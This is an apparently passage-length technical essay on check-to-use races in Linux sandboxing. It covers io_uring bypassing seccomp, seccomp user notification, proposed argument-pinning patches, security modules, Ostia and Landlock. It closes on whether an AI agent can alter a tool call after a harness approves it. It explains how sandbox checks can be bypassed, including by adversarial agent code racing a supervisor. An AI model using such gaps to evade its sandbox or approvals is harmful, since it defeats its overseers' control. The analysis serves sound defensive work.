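In 2019, Linux gained io_uring, a faster way for programs to make requests to the kernel. The program writes its requests to a queue in shared memory, and the kernel carries them out. One system call can submit a batch of requests, and in one mode a kernel thread watches the queue so that the program needn't make a call. At first io_uring handled reading and writing files, but developers soon added opening files, connecting to other computers and sending messages.

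A seccomp filter runs only on system calls, so it never examines io_uring requests. LWN's *Task-level io_uring restrictions* (2026) concludes that giving a filtered program access to io_uring "almost certainly" lets it bypass the sandbox entirely. In Anderson's terms, the check is no longer always invoked. Even a filter that could read the queue would have a TOCTOU gap, because the queue is in shared memory.

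For years, the only safe option was to block the system call that sets up an io_uring queue, because Docker and similar systems had no finer control. Jens Axboe, who created io_uring, acknowledged this in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) and called it a gap that needed closing. Blocking the setup call may not be quite enough, since Cook pointed out that a process can receive an existing queue from another process and use it without making any io_uring call. He added that creating such a queue takes administrator rights, which limits the danger.

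Axboe's solution gives io_uring its own filters. As he explained in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026), the kernel first copies the data it needs for each request out of the program's memory, then carries out the request. The new filters run between these two steps, on the copy that the kernel will use. They are written in classic BPF, so unprivileged programs can install them. Thorsten Leemhuis, who follows kernel development closely, reported that they went into Linux 7.0.

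These filters can read the flags of openat2, including the field that controls how the kernel follows the path. So Linux can now check those flags when the request comes through io_uring, but not when the program makes the ordinary system call. Lutomirski had proposed the same order of steps in 2019. It was easier in io_uring, which already copied the data before acting on it and had no existing filters of this kind to stay compatible with.

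Structures that grow were a problem here too. Brauner asked what would happen if a filter and the kernel used different sizes for the data, and Axboe's *[PATCHSET 0/2] cBPF filter API adjustment* (2026) has each filter declare the size it expects. According to the liburing Manual's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, the kernel rejects a filter that expects more data than the kernel can supply, but normally accepts one that expects less, unless the filter's author has requested an exact match. An old filter may therefore keep running without checking newer fields, the risk that Sarai's effective size was meant to avoid.

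The filters can check the type of a new network connection, but the manual lists no field for a file's path. A filter that a process installs for itself applies only to queues the process creates afterwards.

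## Is the argument safe when a separate process does the checking?

A seccomp filter can't read a file path, so Linux lets it pass a system call to a supervisor, a separate process that reads whatever it needs and decides what should happen. This feature, called user notification, works like the earlier systems Janus and Systrace, where the caller waited while another process examined its arguments. Whether it shares their flaw depends on how the supervisor answers.

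According to the Linux kernel documentation, the feature may suit container managers that want to change how calls such as mounting a file system behave. A program in a container usually isn't allowed to mount one, but the manager, which has more rights, can inspect the request and carry out a harmless mount for it.

### The path of a notification

When a process installs a filter of this kind, the kernel gives it a file descriptor called the listener. The process hands the listener to the supervisor and becomes the "target", the Linux manual's word for whatever the filter applies to. The listener belongs to the filter, so calls from any process the target starts arrive there too. A call then goes through four steps:

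1. A thread in the target makes a system call. The filter examines the register values and returns the verdict "notify", and the kernel stops the thread before carrying out the call.
2. The supervisor receives an ID for the notification, the caller's process ID, and the record the filter saw, with the call number and the six argument registers.
3. If an argument is a pointer, the supervisor follows it into the target's memory and copies the data there.
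4. The supervisor sends a response with the same ID, which the kernel uses to match it to the waiting thread.

There are three kinds of response:

| Response | What the target gets | Who reads the argument to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| An error | An error code | Nobody, because the call never runs |
| A result of the supervisor's own | A value the supervisor chose | The supervisor, if it did the work itself |
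| Continue | The result of the original call | The kernel, from the target's memory |

Arch Linux's *seccomp unotify.2.en* describes the continue response as a variation on the normal sequence. This is the response that reopens the gap, because it makes the kernel carry out the original call and follow each pointer into the target's memory, as it would without a supervisor. Only the calling thread has been waiting. The target's other threads and any other process that shares the memory have kept running, and one of them can overwrite a path after the supervisor reads it and before the kernel does.

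This is the race Garfinkel described in Janus, and it meets all four conditions for a TOCTOU flaw. The gap comes from the supervisor's use of memory, and the filter is as safe as before.

Continue is still useful when the supervisor decides from register values alone, because changes in memory can't affect the decision. It is also harmless when nothing depends on the supervisor's check. For example, a container manager might carry out one kind of mount itself and let all others continue, because the kernel will refuse any that the container has no right to make. The program then gains nothing by rewriting the arguments, since the kernel applies its ordinary permission checks to whatever it finds in memory. Continue is dangerous when the supervisor is meant to be stricter than the kernel, as in a sandbox. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the whole mechanism as "explicitly not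 intended as a method implementing security policy".

### Does copying the argument first help?

The Linux kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy every argument out of the target's memory before making any decision, because this allows "an atomic decision on syscall arguments". Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, seems to contradict this advice, saying that copying the data into the supervisor doesn't help. Cong Wang is a kernel developer who works on Sandlock, a sandbox for AI agents that needs no administrator rights.

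They are both right, because they are about different reads. Suppose a supervisor reads a path from the target's memory to check it against its rules, then reads it again to write a log entry or open the file. Another thread can change the path between those two reads. A supervisor avoids this by copying the path once and using only the copy. Wang's point is about a later read. If the supervisor answers "continue", the kernel reads the path from the target's memory again instead of using the supervisor's copy.

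So copying makes the decision consistent, but it protects the use only if the supervisor also performs the operation from its copy. Even then, one race remains, because a thread can change the path before the supervisor reads it, and the supervisor then considers a different file from the one the program asked for. Wang, in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, regarded this as a consistency problem for the program and not a bypass of the policy, which seems right because the supervisor judges the path it read and, if it allows the call, opens that same path.

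### Opening the file for the target

To open a file for the target program, the supervisor copies the path, checks the copy and opens the file itself. The resulting descriptor is in the supervisor's table, where the target can't use it. In 2020, kernel developers added file-descriptor injection, which puts a descriptor for the same open file into the target's table. The supervisor then returns the new descriptor's number as the result of the call, just as an ordinary successful open would.

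The supervisor can inject the descriptor and send the response in a single request. If it used two requests, a signal, which is a notice that can interrupt a program at almost any moment, might arrive between them and leave the target with an open file it doesn't know about. A signal can also interrupt the target during a slow operation, such as when the supervisor is mounting a file system for it. The kernel then abandons the notification even though the work is half done. A filter can prevent this with an option that makes the target ignore non-fatal signals once the supervisor has received the notification.

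With injection, the kernel never follows the target's pointer, so there is no syntactic race. A semantic race is still possible, because the supervisor opens the file by path and someone may redirect part of that path after the check. The supervisor can guard against this with openat2's options for limiting how the kernel follows a path. A filter that blocks the target from calling openat2 doesn't apply to the supervisor.

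Another system call copies a descriptor in the opposite direction, from the target to the supervisor. When the target tries to bind a network connection to an address, the supervisor can copy the descriptor, check its own copy of the address, and do the binding itself. This also solves the problem with Garfinkel's descriptor 7, because the supervisor's copy stays attached to the connection it checked even if a thread in the target makes the number 7 refer to something else.

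### What Syd can and can't do this way

Syd is a sandbox that relies on these methods and runs without administrator rights. Its early documentation, which calls it SydB☮x, describes rules that match file paths and network addresses against patterns, and lists the continue response among the kernel features it needed. By default, Syd refused the calls that let one process debug another or write to its memory. That prevents some ways of changing an argument after it is checked, but it can't stop threads from doing so, because they need no special call to write to memory they share.

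In the discussion that DemiMarie started, Syd's developer, who posts as alip, wrote in 2025 that two decades earlier, carrying out calls on a program's behalf without special rights was "a pipe-dream". Sandboxes had to use ptrace, the interface for debuggers, which was not designed as a security boundary. It stopped the program at the start and end of every system call, and hostile programs could easily detect it and refuse to run. He named the path options of openat2, descriptor injection, and the call that copies descriptors out of the target among the additions that now let Syd attempt to be a boundary without TOCTOU gaps.

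This approach still doesn't work for several calls. He listed clone3, changing the working directory, starting a new program, and opening a file in a mode that only marks its location. At least the first three change the calling process itself, so the supervisor can't make them on the target's behalf. For example, if the supervisor changes its own working directory, the target's stays the same. Injection also fails for some devices. Syd can't give safe access to AMD graphics processors because their device file has limits tied to the process that opens it.

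Syd's developer saw two options for handling clone3. The sandbox could report that the call doesn't exist, as most sandboxes do, or it could reproduce the call completely on the target's behalf, which the kernel offers no reliable way to do. He wanted new system calls that perform such operations on another process, such as changing its working directory. A supervisor could then check its copy of the argument and apply that same copy to the target.

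Wang argued that without something new, unprivileged supervisors could only refuse calls or allow them unconditionally. That overstates the problem, because Syd can allow access to some files and refuse it to others, but it is fair for calls that the supervisor can't perform itself.

### From snapshots to substitute calls

Wang's proposals were meant to make something like the continue response safe. He went through three designs in about six weeks and then spent another six refining the third:

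| Version | Date in 2026 | Where the kernel reads the argument | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | A snapshot in kernel memory | 22 | 1,961 |
| 2 | 14 May | A buffer copied from the supervisor | 10 | 1,011 |
| 3 | 12 June | A sealed mapping in the target's memory | 11 | 1,533 |
| 7 | 24 July | A sealed mapping in the target's memory | 69 | 3,011 |

The line counts include tests and documentation.

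In the first design, the supervisor could have the kernel copy the data behind chosen pointers while the target waited. If the supervisor then let the call continue, the kernel would use its copy instead of reading the target's memory again. This is close to what Janus did with its kernel buffer. Wang noted that the design only made the kernel's usual copy happen earlier. He had considered holding the target's memory pages in place, but the target could still write to them, and the kernel has no way to freeze their contents.

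The kernel fetches arguments in many places, so Wang changed the code for only the four most common cases to look for a snapshot first: paths, network addresses, a new program's arguments, and single buffers for reading or writing. He acknowledged that calls that fetched their arguments elsewhere would still race. He also left out structures that contain further pointers.

Brauner, who had designed clone3, rejected the idea the next day: "Sorry, no. That's just not acceptable at all." He didn't want code for continuing from snapshots throughout the file system layer and the rest of the kernel, and he thought the approach was "just screaming for security issues". Anything like it would have to be a general mechanism that worked without special handling in the code for individual system calls. His objection is strong because the kernel would silently go back to reading the target's memory in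 any place a developer overlooked. Wang agreed within two days and proposed a different approach.

In the second design, the supervisor supplies the arguments for a substitute call, along with a buffer that holds the data for any pointers. The kernel copies the buffer, performs the operation with one of its internal functions and gives the target the result. It never reads the target's memory for that call, and the code that implements ordinary system calls doesn't change. But each supported call needs its own function, and Wang had written only three, for opening a file, binding to an address and writing data.

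Lutomirski, who had proposed a form of deep argument inspection in 2019, replied that a bad implementation would resemble set_fs, an old kernel mechanism that let kernel code pass its own memory to routines written to read a process's memory. He called set_fs "awful" and asked Wang not to bring back anything like it. Janus's buffer had carried a similar risk. Lutomirski said that a good implementation would need many new kernel entry points that nothing else would use. Wang answered that his three functions already existed for the kernel's own use and that he didn't expect the list ever to exceed ten.

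Lutomirski suggested two alternatives. One was an interface that would let the supervisor issue system calls on the target directly, much as Syd's developer had wanted. The other was to place a read-only region owned by the supervisor in the target's memory and point the call's arguments there.

Wang doubted that the second would work for sandboxes like his, which start programs they didn't write. Starting a program replaces all the process's memory, including any region set up in advance, and the sandbox gets no safe moment to set up another before the new program runs. Lutomirski replied that the program didn't need to cooperate. The supervisor could let the program run until its first system call, which stops the thread, and the kernel could install the region then. Wang tried this and found it "much easier than I thought".

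### How the sealed mapping works

The third design appeared in June, in Wang's *[RFC PATCH v3 0/3] seccomp* (2026). It uses a memfd, a file that exists only in memory. The supervisor creates the file and seals it so that nobody can write to it through a new handle, though the supervisor keeps an older mapping through which it can still change the contents. When the target makes a system call with a path, the following happens:

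1. The supervisor asks the kernel to map the memfd into the target's memory. The mapping, which Wang calls a pin, is read-only, and no thread in the target can remove it, move it, make it writable or put another mapping in its place.
2. The supervisor copies the path from the target's memory, checks the copy, and writes the approved path into the memfd. It appears in the pin at once, because both mappings show the same file.
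3. The supervisor sends a redirect response, which gives a new value for the register that held the path's address. The new value points into the pin.
4. The kernel confirms that the new address is inside the pin and runs the original system call, which reads the approved path.
5. When the call finishes, the kernel restores the register's original value.

The check in step 4 covers the whole range of memory that the supervisor says the call will read. If the pin starts at address b and is s bytes long, and the redirected argument starts at p and is ℓ bytes long, the kernel requires

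b ≤ p and p + ℓ ≤ b + s.

Checking only the starting address would not be enough, because a long argument could start near the end of the pin and extend into memory that the target can write to.

The register has to be restored because some compiled programs assume that a system call leaves its argument registers unchanged. Lutomirski warned that if this assumption failed only under a sandbox, the resulting bugs would be "absolutely miserable to debug".

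CerbNG's attempt to make arguments read-only failed partly because it protected pages that the program was already using. A pin is a new page with none of the target's data on it, so no thread has a legitimate reason to write there. The seals also block the ways to bypass page protection that Watson described. The supervisor can reuse a pin until the target exits or starts another program, but it must not overwrite a path that an earlier call may still be reading, because that would create another race.

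A redirect also works for some calls that injection can't handle, because the target itself makes the call. Wang made sure that a redirected call could start a new program. In that case, the kernel copies the program's path out of the pin before discarding the old memory. Changing the working directory should work too, because that call only reads a path.

### What a redirect leaves out

Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 6/7] docs/seccomp*, calls the mechanism "deliberately narrow" and lists its limits. The supervisor can redirect only arguments that the call reads. A call that tries to write a result into the pin fails, which rules out arguments that are both read and written. The earlier copying systems could not handle these arguments either. Calls that wait for something, such as a timer, are poor candidates, because the kernel can resume some of them after a signal without notifying the supervisor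 again.

None of the calls that create processes or threads can be redirected. The new process or thread would start with the substituted register values, but the kernel would restore the originals only in its parent. This restriction applies to clone3, the call that has caused sandboxes the most trouble, so sandboxes would still have to report that clone3 doesn't exist.

A redirect also can't change which system call runs, so a supervisor can't turn a call to openat into one to openat2, whose options would keep the path inside a directory. The pin guarantees that the kernel reads the approved text, but the kernel then follows that text through the file system, and another process may have changed where it leads. A sandbox that redirects paths is therefore vulnerable to the same semantic races as Janus. Injection is better for opening files, because the supervisor controls how the kernel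 follows the path.

### The filter that had already run

Lutomirski thought the third design made sense in principle but wrote "Here there be dragons" about the redirect. His main security objection concerned processes with several filters. The kernel runs all of them on each call and applies the strictest result. For example, a container's outer filter might forbid unshare, a call that creates new namespaces. A program in the container can add a second filter that notifies its own supervisor about a call the outer filter allows. If that supervisor can then redirect the call to unshare, the kernel runs unshare without the outer filter checking it.

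This would be another TOCTOU gap, and a surprising one, because it affects register values. These are safe in an ordinary filter because nobody can change them between the check and the use, but a redirect changes them in that interval.

Wang's redirect changes a call's arguments but not its number, which rules out Lutomirski's exact example. But an outer filter may also check arguments. For instance, it might let a program open files only for reading, and an inner supervisor could change the flags in the register after that check. So the kernel has to check the changed call again. Wang first suggested running the outer filters again and taking the strictest verdict. After more discussion, he settled on running them one at a time, moving outward from the filter that sent the notification, and stopping at the first that doesn't allow the new call.

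Signals were the other difficulty. A signal can interrupt a system call, and the kernel may restart the call afterwards. If the registers still hold the substituted values, the program's signal handler can read them, or the restarted call can use them. Wang admitted that he had missed this. In later versions, the kernel restores the original registers before handling the signal, and a restarted call normally goes back to the supervisor, which must then give a consistent answer. Lutomirski considered a full solution "extremely complex" and suggested limiting each process to one supervisor that can redirect calls. Wang adopted that limit.

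For a day or so in late June, Wang planned to drop the redirect and have the kernel run a call named by the supervisor, using a temporary set of registers so that nothing would need restoring. Lutomirski asked what would happen to other kernel code that looks up the current call's registers, and to calls that need restarting. He added that changing the call number without changing the registers could also cause errors in code that works out which calling convention is in use. Wang went back to the redirect in version 4, posted as *[PATCH v4 0/6] seccomp* (2026) without the "RFC" (request for comments) label that had marked the earlier versions as drafts.

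### Whether to have this boundary at all

Cook asked what would use the feature and said he would prefer that no security boundary depend on user notification, because it has too many corner cases. Wang replied that Sandlock would be the first user and that he was getting by with "an ugly ptrace", which was slow.

That reply answers the question about users but not the one about corner cases. It also weakens part of Wang's original argument, because he had written in May that unprivileged supervisors couldn't use ptrace at all, and Syd's developer described many unprivileged sandboxes that had used it. The case for the new feature is therefore mostly about speed and convenience, which Cook has to weigh against the risk of adding complicated code to a part of the kernel where he wants no surprises.

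The later versions give some support to Cook's caution. Mike Rapoport, another kernel developer, reported the day after version 4 came out that it broke the tests for the kernel's memory management. The changelog in Wang's *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp* (2026) lists several more problems of this sort. One involved 32-bit programs, for which the kernel uses only the lower half of a 64-bit register, so it might have checked one address and used another. Version 5 prevents this by cutting the redirected address down to 32 bits before confirming that it is inside the pin. Version 7 counts pins toward the limit on the target's memory.

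The series also grew to touch 69 files, three times as many as the version Brauner had rejected for spreading through the kernel. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those changes only tell existing functions which process's memory to work on. Brauner had objected to making the code that fetches arguments aware of the feature, which these changes don't do. Developers also found and fixed these problems during review, before anyone relied on the code.

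### Adversarial agents or untrusted tasks?

Wang had presented the problem in terms of AI. His first proposal described coding agents that start helper programs, run compilers and follow paths chosen by a model. He warned of "an adversarial agent" that starts a second thread to change an argument after the supervisor has inspected it. His second version summarized the threat as adversarial AI agents in the same address space, meaning they share one process's memory.

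Lutomirski objected to this description, saying that adversarial AI agents weren't a threat model that made sense here. He thought Wang meant "multiple tasks, all running untrusted code, potentially sharing an address space", where "task" is the kernel's term for a thread or process. Wang agreed to change the wording, and his letters introducing versions 3 and 7 describe uncooperative programs without mentioning AI.

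Lutomirski's version is more precise about what the kernel has to defend against. A language model doesn't normally run inside the process the supervisor is watching. A race needs a thread that can write to the argument's memory, and the code for that thread can come from a model, a downloaded package or a human attacker. The model doesn't have to be hostile, because a benign agent can still install and run a malicious package.

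Wang did identify why the problem matters more now. Agents routinely run code that nobody has read, and people want to confine it without setting up a container or a virtual machine. A program started by a tool call makes ordinary system calls. If a supervisor approves them with a continue response, the gap described here exists no matter how the tool call itself was checked.

### The state of the patches

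The kernel had not adopted the series by early November 2026. Version 7 of the series adds to the kernel's documentation page on seccomp, but in November that page did not describe pins or redirects. Supervisors on a standard kernel still have to refuse a call, perform it themselves, or let it continue and accept that its arguments may change.

The November page describes another new option, for signals that arrive before the supervisor has received a notification. With this option, the kernel withdraws the notification, lets the program's signal handler run, and then restarts the call from the beginning, including the filter. The handler may have changed the memory that the arguments point to, so the supervisor must check the restarted call again. According to the documentation, the option "does not provide an argument snapshot or prevent TOCTOU".

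## Where can an operating system place the check so that it holds?

A supervisor's continue response is unsafe because the kernel reads the path again after the supervisor has approved it. Two established methods avoid that second reading. The kernel can make the check itself after it has read the path and found the file, or a trusted process can check the path, open the file and give the program only the open file.

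### The order of events in a system call

The session that Cook and Brauner led in 2019 on deep argument inspection was largely about where a check belongs. As LWN reported in *Leading items* (2019), Cook described what happens to a call once it enters the kernel:

1. A debugger using ptrace can examine the call and change anything about it, including its number.
2. Seccomp filters run on the register values.
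3. The code for that system call copies the arguments from the process's memory and turns them into kernel objects, such as the file that a path leads to.
4. The kernel calls its security modules, which can accept or reject the operation.
5. The kernel carries out the operation on those objects.

Cook said ptrace and seccomp were in the wrong place for a reliable check, because other threads can change the arguments until the kernel copies them at step 3. Security modules are in the right place, because by step 4 the kernel has its own copy and has found the object it will act on.

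The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework adds access checks at fixed points in the kernel's code, called hooks. Many Linux distributions use LSM modules such as SELinux and AppArmor. When a program opens an existing file, the kernel follows the path once, passes the file it found to the module, and then opens that same file. The kernel holds a reference to the file throughout, so later changes to the path don't affect which file it opens. This removes the double reading, the first of the four conditions for a TOCTOU flaw.

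A reference fixes only which file is used, but some checks also depend on properties that another thread could change, such as the user a process runs as. Those checks need a lock. In the TrustedBSD framework, which Watson helped design for FreeBSD and which Mac OS X adopted, the kernel must already hold a lock on the object when it calls a policy. Watson contrasts this with kauth, a framework in NetBSD and Mac OS X that can consult an ordinary process. The kernel can't hold some of its locks while it waits for that process to reply.

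Cook had pointed out another advantage of security modules a month before the session. A module can block every way of manipulating a file, while someone writing a filter may forbid opening it with open and forget openat. But Cook also worried that the hooks were so deep in the kernel that only kernel developers would understand them.

H. Peter Anvin, another kernel developer, disagreed that seccomp was in the wrong place. He argued that moving its filters deeper would expose more kernel code to attack, and he was willing to accept that seccomp couldn't do everything people wanted. His point holds for seccomp's main job, keeping hostile programs away from kernel code, because much of that code has already run by step 4. Others at the session seemed to agree that security modules should handle files and other kernel objects, and seccomp should handle flags.

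However, only an administrator could set up a security module, so a browser couldn't use one to confine itself. Cook had explored connecting seccomp to a security module, but the result looked "really scary" to him because it was so complex.

### The same path, a different file

Copying a path early prevents its text from changing, but the path can still end up leading to a different file. Cook and Brauner (2019) noted in *Deep Argument Inspection* that someone can rename a file between the check and the use.

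Suppose a program may read only files in "/project", and it asks to open "/project/data/list.txt". The checker follows the path to a harmless file and approves it. Before the kernel follows the same path, someone replaces the directory "data" with a symbolic link to a directory elsewhere. The path's text hasn't changed, but the kernel now follows it outside "/project".

One common defense is to canonicalize the path, which means converting it to an equivalent absolute path with no links. The second version of Janus did this inside the kernel before each check. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) explains that this helps with relative paths, such as "../list.txt", whose meaning changes if someone moves the directory they start from. It doesn't help with links, because any directory in the canonical path can still become a link afterwards, however often the checker canonicalizes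 it.

These races occur because the system looks up the path twice, once for the check and once for the use. A program can avoid the second lookup by opening the file first, examining it through the open file descriptor, and only then deciding whether to use it. This order needs some care, because opening a file can itself have effects, such as emptying the file if it is opened with the option to truncate it.

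With the path options of openat2, the kernel enforces a limit while it follows the path. openat2 can refuse symbolic links anywhere in a path, whereas an older flag for open refuses one only in the last part. Another option confines the path to a starting directory, so the kernel rejects absolute paths and any link or ".." that would lead outside. If someone renames directories during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a ".." stayed inside, the call fails and the program can try again.

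This guarantees that the file is inside the starting directory, but someone who can write to that directory can still replace one file in it with another. The option therefore suits a rule about a whole directory better than a rule about one particular file.

### Letting a trusted process open the file

Garfinkel designed his next sandbox, Ostia, around the second approach. A small kernel module blocks every call that would give the program direct access to a file or network connection. Each sandboxed process has an agent, a trusted process that makes those calls for it. Opening a file takes four steps:

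1. A library in the program's memory sends the agent a message containing the path.
2. The agent checks the path it received against the policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the agent opens the file.
4. The agent passes the descriptor to the program, which then reads or writes the file directly.

The program's threads can keep changing the original path, but nothing reads it after the message is sent. The agent doesn't need to lock the program's memory, because the call uses the agent's own path, working directory and descriptors. The library doesn't have to be trustworthy either, because if a hostile program bypasses it and makes the system call directly, the kernel module refuses the call.

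Garfinkel and colleagues caution that delegation alone doesn't prevent every race. An agent that checks a path and then opens it carelessly has the same problem as xterm. Delegation helps because the agent controls how it opens the file, so it can use the safe methods that the operating system provides. A sandbox that only approves calls depends on every program inside it to use them.

The file-opening request goes through the three arrangements as follows:

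| | Supervisor with a continue response | Security module | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the path from the program's memory | The supervisor, then the kernel | The kernel, once | The kernel, once, to deliver the message |
| When the check happens | Before the kernel looks up the file | After the lookup, before the file opens | Before or while the agent opens the file |
| What prevents a change | Nothing | A reference to the file, and in TrustedBSD also a lock | The agent's own copy of the path, then its descriptor |

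Ostia's kernel module had about 200 lines and took a few days to write, while the module for the second version of Janus had 1,400 lines and took many weeks. Each system's trusted process had roughly 3,000 lines.

The drawback is that the agent has to imitate the program it serves by keeping track of its working directory, user identity and default permissions for new files. Otherwise, it may open the wrong file or open it with the wrong rights. Each process also needs its own agent, because a shared one could get stuck waiting for a message on behalf of one process while the process meant to send it waited for the agent. Like Syd, an agent can't start a new program for another process, so Ostia's kernel module had to provide a special call for that.

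Plash, a command shell by Mark Seaborn, used the same approach without changing the kernel. According to Packet Storm's *plash 1.6.tar.gz*, it runs each program in a directory jail under a temporary user ID, with a modified version of the standard C library. When the program opens a file, the library sends a message to a file server, which returns a descriptor. Native Client's *rpc for file open* describes the exchange as two system calls on one socket, one to send the request and one to receive the reply. Two threads can't safely make these calls at the same time, so the library needs a lock to keep their replies from getting mixed up.

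Replacing the library was awkward. In a message quoted in *Re: RFS: Plash* (2005), Seaborn explained that Plash had to replace every system call that used file names, including those the library made internally. A newer version of the library made many of these calls in ways that Plash could no longer intercept from outside. Seccomp's user notification avoids this problem because the kernel catches the calls however the program makes them, and a supervisor can inject the descriptor. The gVisor sandbox also uses the idea. In its file protocol, described in *LInux SAndbox FileSystem (LISAFS) Protocol* (2024), a trusted server carries out file operations for untrusted programs.

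### A security module without administrator rights

In 2019, Cook hoped that Landlock would give ordinary programs access to the LSM hooks. Landlock was then an unfinished project that let a program attach eBPF code to the hooks. Other developers didn't want to expose the hooks' internal details, and someone at the session warned that such code could help with timing attacks. The version of Landlock included in Linux 5.13 in 2021 instead has a fixed list of rights, such as reading a file or removing a directory. The fixed list also partly addresses Cook's worry about who could understand the hooks.

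To use Landlock, a process first lists the kinds of action to restrict. It then adds exceptions, such as permission to read anything in a certain directory, which it identifies by an open file descriptor. It then applies the rules to itself. It can add more restrictions later but can't remove any, and its child processes inherit them. Landlock is safe to offer to untrusted programs because its rules can only take access away. A process without administrator rights must also give up the ability to gain new rights by starting a privileged program.

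Salaün (2026), in *Landlock LSM*, states as a design principle that Landlock controls access to kernel objects and leaves system-call arguments to seccomp. Landlock attaches its rules to inodes, the kernel's records of files and directories, which exist independently of their names. Each set of rules that a process applies forms a layer, up to a maximum of 16. Write Rᵢ(o) for the actions that layer i allows on an object o and everything beneath it. Landlock allows action a on file f if

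for every layer i that restricts a, there is an object o on the path from f up to the root with a ∈ Rᵢ(o).

For example, one layer might allow a process to read files in "/project", and another only files in "/project/public". The process can't read a file in "/project/private" because only the first layer allows it.

When the process opens a file, the kernel copies the path, follows it and passes the file it found to Landlock. Landlock works upward from that file through its parent directories, looking for rules. If a symbolic link in the path led to the system's password file, Landlock starts from the password file and finds no rule that allows access, no matter when someone put the link there.

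Permission depends on where a file sits in the directory tree, so a process might try to gain access by moving the file. Landlock therefore refuses any move or new link that would widen access to the file. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, lists an error, since corrected, in which renaming or linking could still widen access after someone had moved a directory out of the part of the file system that a mount made visible.

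Landlock also records some rights with the open file. If a process may write to a file but not shorten it, that limit stays with the file descriptor even when the process passes the descriptor to another process that isn't sandboxed. Likewise, a process can still use files it opened before applying the rules.

### What object rules leave out

A rule attached to an object can't depend on which system call the program used. The object must also already exist, so a process can cover a future file only by attaching the rule to the directory that will contain it. Many text editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. A rule on the old file won't cover the new one, which is another reason to attach rules to directories.

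Containers often combine several directories into one view with OverlayFS, a Linux file system. Landlock treats the combined view and the original directories as separate sets of files, so a rule for one has no effect on the other.

Landlock also covers only some operations. According to Salaün, it can't yet restrict changing a file's permissions or owner, or looking up its size and other details. Its network rules apply to port numbers, so they can't express Sysjail's rule about which address a program may use. Each new type of restriction needs new kernel code. For example, a Linux commit of April 2026 put a check inside the kernel's lookup of named Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

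Users then have to wait for the new kernel to reach them. Landlock's fifth newsletter reported that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 had enabled Landlock by default, but only with features up to version 5 of its interface. The documentation advises programs to use whatever Landlock features the running kernel supports, so the same program may have a weaker sandbox on an older system.

The interface had reached version 12 by October 2026. Version 8, which came with Linux 7.0, lets a process apply rules to all its threads at once. Before that, the rules covered only the calling thread and any it started later, so other threads already running stayed unrestricted unless the program restricted them separately. Version 10 added rules for UDP, the network protocol that most address lookups use.

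Landlock version 12 can restrict which kinds of namespace a process creates or joins. Most sandboxes block clone3 because seccomp can't read its flags. Landlock makes its check after the kernel has read the flags, and the same rule covers clone, clone3 and unshare. A sandbox that blocks clone3 only to prevent new namespaces could therefore allow it on a kernel with this version.

### Asking about a refusal

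Landlock suits programs whose needs are known in advance. A package manager or code editor may need a folder that nobody anticipated, and Landlock then returns an error. Since Linux 6.15, the kernel can log these refusals so that someone can correct the rules afterwards, but the program's original request still fails.

Tingmao Wang (not the Cong Wang who proposed pins) wants a supervisor to learn when Landlock refuses something and change the rules while the program waits. Suess (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, replies to the plan, which has three stages. The first lets a process exclude expected refusals from the log, the second lets a supervisor change rules already in force, and the third notifies the supervisor of refusals.

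The supervisor might have no safe way to approve the request directly. When a program creates or deletes a file, Landlock's hook can't wait for an answer, because the kernel has locked the directory. The hook would have to return first and leave the program waiting elsewhere. Tingmao Wang warned that allowing the original access after that could introduce a TOCTOU problem. Instead, the supervisor would add a rule that permits the access. The kernel would then make the final decision where it handles the object, by checking the request against the new rules.

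Changing rules while they are in use creates another race. Suppose the supervisor moves a permission from the directory "/a" to "/a/b" while Landlock is checking a file in "/a/b". Landlock may check "/a/b" before the permission is added there and "/a" after it is removed, and so refuse an access that both the old and new rules allow. The proposal avoids this by having each check use one complete set of rules from start to finish.

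The developers also have to choose how to deliver the notifications. Suess objected to using seccomp's user notification because the supervisor would again have to read paths from the program's memory. Linux's file-monitoring interface, fanotify, reports events after the security modules have run. But it currently requires administrator rights to pause an access until someone decides whether to allow it, and it has no events for network connections. Suess thought a new interface was the most workable choice.

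Tingmao Wang (2026) wrote in the summary of a talk scheduled for October 2026 that the first of the extensions had gone into Linux 7.2, while supervision remained a proposal. Meanwhile, the libturnstile library lets sandboxes request decisions about new accesses on existing kernels. It combines seccomp's user notification with bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second place in the file system.

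## Can a model rewrite a tool call after it has been checked?

A model usually can't rewrite a tool call after it has been checked, because it has no access to the copy the harness has parsed. If the harness checks and runs that same copy, there is no syntactic race. But some harnesses save the call and read it back later, or let other software alter it after the check, so the arguments that run can differ from the approved ones.

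### One file write, step by step

Suppose an agent that summarizes meetings makes a tool call to write a file. The call has two arguments: the path "notes/summary.md" and a few lines of text as the content.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude "never runs anything on its own". Claude finishes its response before the application acts on the call, and produces nothing more until the application returns the result in a new request.

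In a harness that parses the call once, the first of the four conditions holds, because the policy check reads the path and content and the executor reads them again. The second fails because both read the same object in the harness's memory, where the model can't write. The third fails in this simple loop because the model is idle between the check and the use. The fourth holds because nothing compares the two readings, but that does no harm when the second and third fail.

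The third condition is the less dependable of the two that fail. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system for businesses that saves the whole call as a snapshot and asks someone to approve it while the agent carries on with other tasks. Once the call is approved, the system runs it from the snapshot. The model can therefore write text and make other calls throughout the wait, but it can't change the snapshot unless one of its tools can write to where the system keeps it.

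The answer depends partly on what counts as the agent. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) count the model, its tools, the software that runs it and the computer it runs on as part of the agent. An attacker who controls all of that can change anything in the harness's memory, so on their definition every approval that the harness handles in its own process is unsafe. They treat this as an assumption about the attacker and leave it out of their counts. The assumption is fair for an agent that can run any command with the same rights as the harness, but too strong for one whose only tool writes to a notes folder.

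This reasoning covers only the calls that the harness carries out. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, and those calls have usually finished before the application is notified, so it can't refuse them. The reasoning also covers only the text of the arguments. The content argument is the data itself, but the path argument names a file, and a different file can take that name after the check.

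### When the check and the executor read different versions

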